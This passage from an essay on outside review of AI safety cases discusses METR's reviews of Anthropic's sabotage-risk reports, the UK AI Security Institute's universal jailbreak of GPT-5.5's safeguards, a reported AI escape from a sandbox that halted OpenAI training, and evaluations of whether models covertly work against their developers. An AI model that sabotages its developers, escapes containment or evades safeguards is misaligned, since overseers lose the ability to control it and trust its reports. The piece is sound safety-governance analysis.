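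METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. As a result, METR dropped or downgraded several objections. Anthropic also told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse at a suspicious task than the report said. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that the other results contained undetected errors.

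Access also changed how a survey could be interpreted. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 staff believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic's system card disclosed this, so a diligent outsider could have found it. But an outsider could not have learned how Anthropic followed up, and METR was not sure how much pressure the follow-up had put on the five.

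Some of METR's objections would be familiar to a safety engineer. The alignment tests had no pass mark, because Anthropic never specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before this counted as evidence of dangerous goals. METR also wanted testable statements of the abilities that sabotage would require. Seeing confidential documents didn't solve either problem, because the documents did not contain the decisions that Anthropic first needed to make.

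### Agreeing with a conclusion for other reasons

METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence was based partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

A second review that spring covered the section on whether a model could automate research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one.

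Experience with a deployed model is better evidence for some claims than for others. Many people would like to automate their research, so if a widely available model could do it, somebody would probably have noticed within weeks. But a few weeks of use are poor evidence about rare failures. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, a few weeks without a failure justify confidence in only about as many weeks more.

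The conclusion also goes out of date quickly, because METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) limits it to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and specifically excludes Claude Mythos Preview. Two people can also agree that the risk is "very low" while having quite different levels of risk in mind, since the phrase is neither a frequency nor a comparison with a target.

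### Tests of a system that then changes

Hands-on testing is another form of access. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before the model's release and found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious case. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test that final version itself.

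OpenAI had outside testers, but it chose them and reported their findings. Transformer therefore overstates the case only slightly when it concludes that the public has just OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The institute had shown that the earlier safeguards failed. To draw a conclusion about the released safeguards, it would have needed a record of exactly what OpenAI had changed and time to repeat the test.

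OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 should give evaluators longer and deeper access. ITPro reports that the evaluators may receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs, and may talk to the staff responsible. The four organisations have different jobs:

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
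|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training |
| Goodfire | The behaviour of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

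This is far more than DeepMind's reviewers had. It should let evaluators watch a model as it changes, which would avoid the problem the British institute faced. But none of the four jobs includes judging a system's total risk against a target. Four good reports on separate parts of the system could all be reassuring and still miss a cause that connects those parts. OpenAI says this is only a first phase, with reports still to come.

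### When the records exist and are wrong

The loss of the Nimrod aircraft shows that a complete set of documents is not enough to establish that a system is safe. The Nimrod had a safety case, with a hazard log, risk ratings and an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. The Ministry of Defence's project team signed off the work, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without having read BAE's reports.

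The log even included the hazard from the hot pipe that Haddon-Cave later blamed for igniting the fuel, but the project team had rated the risk as tolerable. According to Haddon-Cave, many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. For them, the safety case documented what they already believed. Critics call this "paper safety", and it can occur however extensive the documentation is.

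The case suggests that publishing a hazard log would not settle the matter, but the faults were visible in the records. The number of open entries alone would have given a reader good reason to refuse the handover, and investigators could later show who had rated the fire risk and on what basis. DeepMind's reviewers had no such entries to examine.

A reviewer should therefore look for signs that people use the records. One sign is an entry that engineers reopened after a near miss. Another is a decision that went against the project, such as the coding agent company's refusal to allow changes to service-wide settings. If every hazard has been "closed" since the first week and no rating has ever gone up, the reviewer should suspect that nobody has looked at the log after that week. DeepMind's reviewers similarly want evidence that a safety case has helped people understand the risk rather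 than satisfied a requirement.

### Whether companies will produce sound cases at all

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is sceptical for a different reason. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he argues that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies probably won't manage in time to produce safety cases showing that it poses almost no existential risk. He also argues that they are unlikely to stop and wait until they can.

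If he is right, a law that demanded a full safety case before every release might produce safety only on paper, because a company that must have a convincing document by a fixed date will find a way to write one. Events since then mostly fit his view of how long companies are willing to wait. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. That is long enough to repair a sandbox but far too short to develop a new assurance method.

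His argument is weaker against the individual records. A hazard log doesn't have to prove that a system is safe, and it is useful from the day someone starts it. A company that will never complete a high-assurance case can still write down its hazards, define what counts as a failed test, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Those records would also help a reviewer show that a case is inadequate, which may be the most valuable thing a reviewer can do if Greenblatt's forecast is correct.

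### Confidentiality and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some records. A full description of a monitoring system would help someone trying to get past it, and details of training would help competitors. METR found Anthropic's redactions in the 2025 report reasonable on both grounds and confirmed that the public version marked every redaction. Such a statement helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a missing passage would have changed the conclusion. DeepMind's reviewers propose much the same arrangement, in which a developer states that further evidence exists, explains what it supports, and shows it to trusted reviewers where possible.

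The reviewer then depends on the developer for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, though METR only changed the wording of one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies already had no right to approve the industry-wide publication, although METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

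The review's financial cost is small compared with the risk. Suppose a review that took four person-months, as DeepMind's did, would cost the cloud company $100,000. If the agent could edit service-wide settings and 1% of its dangerous changes got past all four barriers, severe outages would cost at least $10 million a year on average. A review with even a 1% chance of leading the company to remove the shared cause would pay for itself within a year.

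Time is a more serious constraint. In three months the agent would submit about 25,000 changes, and the company might replace the model before the reviewers finished. METR's first Opus 4.6 review took about three weeks, helped by Anthropic's quick answers, and by then the model was already in public use. Reviewers could work faster if the records were ready at the start, because they would not have to spend weeks reconstructing the system.

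An outside reviewer can replace some missing records more easily than others. The reviewer can grade criticality from a fairly rough description, but has almost no chance of finding an undisclosed component that two safeguards share.

| Record missing | Question left unanswered | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| System description | Which system, version and setting does the conclusion cover? | A model drawn from public documents; tests of the released version |
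| Hazard log | Did anyone look for other routes to harm? | The reviewer's own hazard analysis; incidents at other companies |
| Risk estimate | How often will the safeguards have to work? | Usage figures and counts of faults in similar systems |
| Risk target | How much risk is acceptable? | A threshold from law or another industry, clearly labelled as the reviewer's choice |
| Criticality class | How strict must the evidence be? | The reviewer's own grading of severity, exposure and controllability |
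| Safety requirements and traceability | Does a test result count as a pass? | Pass marks that the reviewer and developer agree before testing |
| Fault tree | Could one cause defeat several safeguards? | Questions about shared models, data and tools; tests of the whole chain |
| Residual risk record | Which doubts did the developer accept, and why? | An assurance checklist, checked through interviews with staff |
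| Conditions for reassessment | When does the conclusion stop applying? | A conclusion limited to named models, as in METR's reviews |
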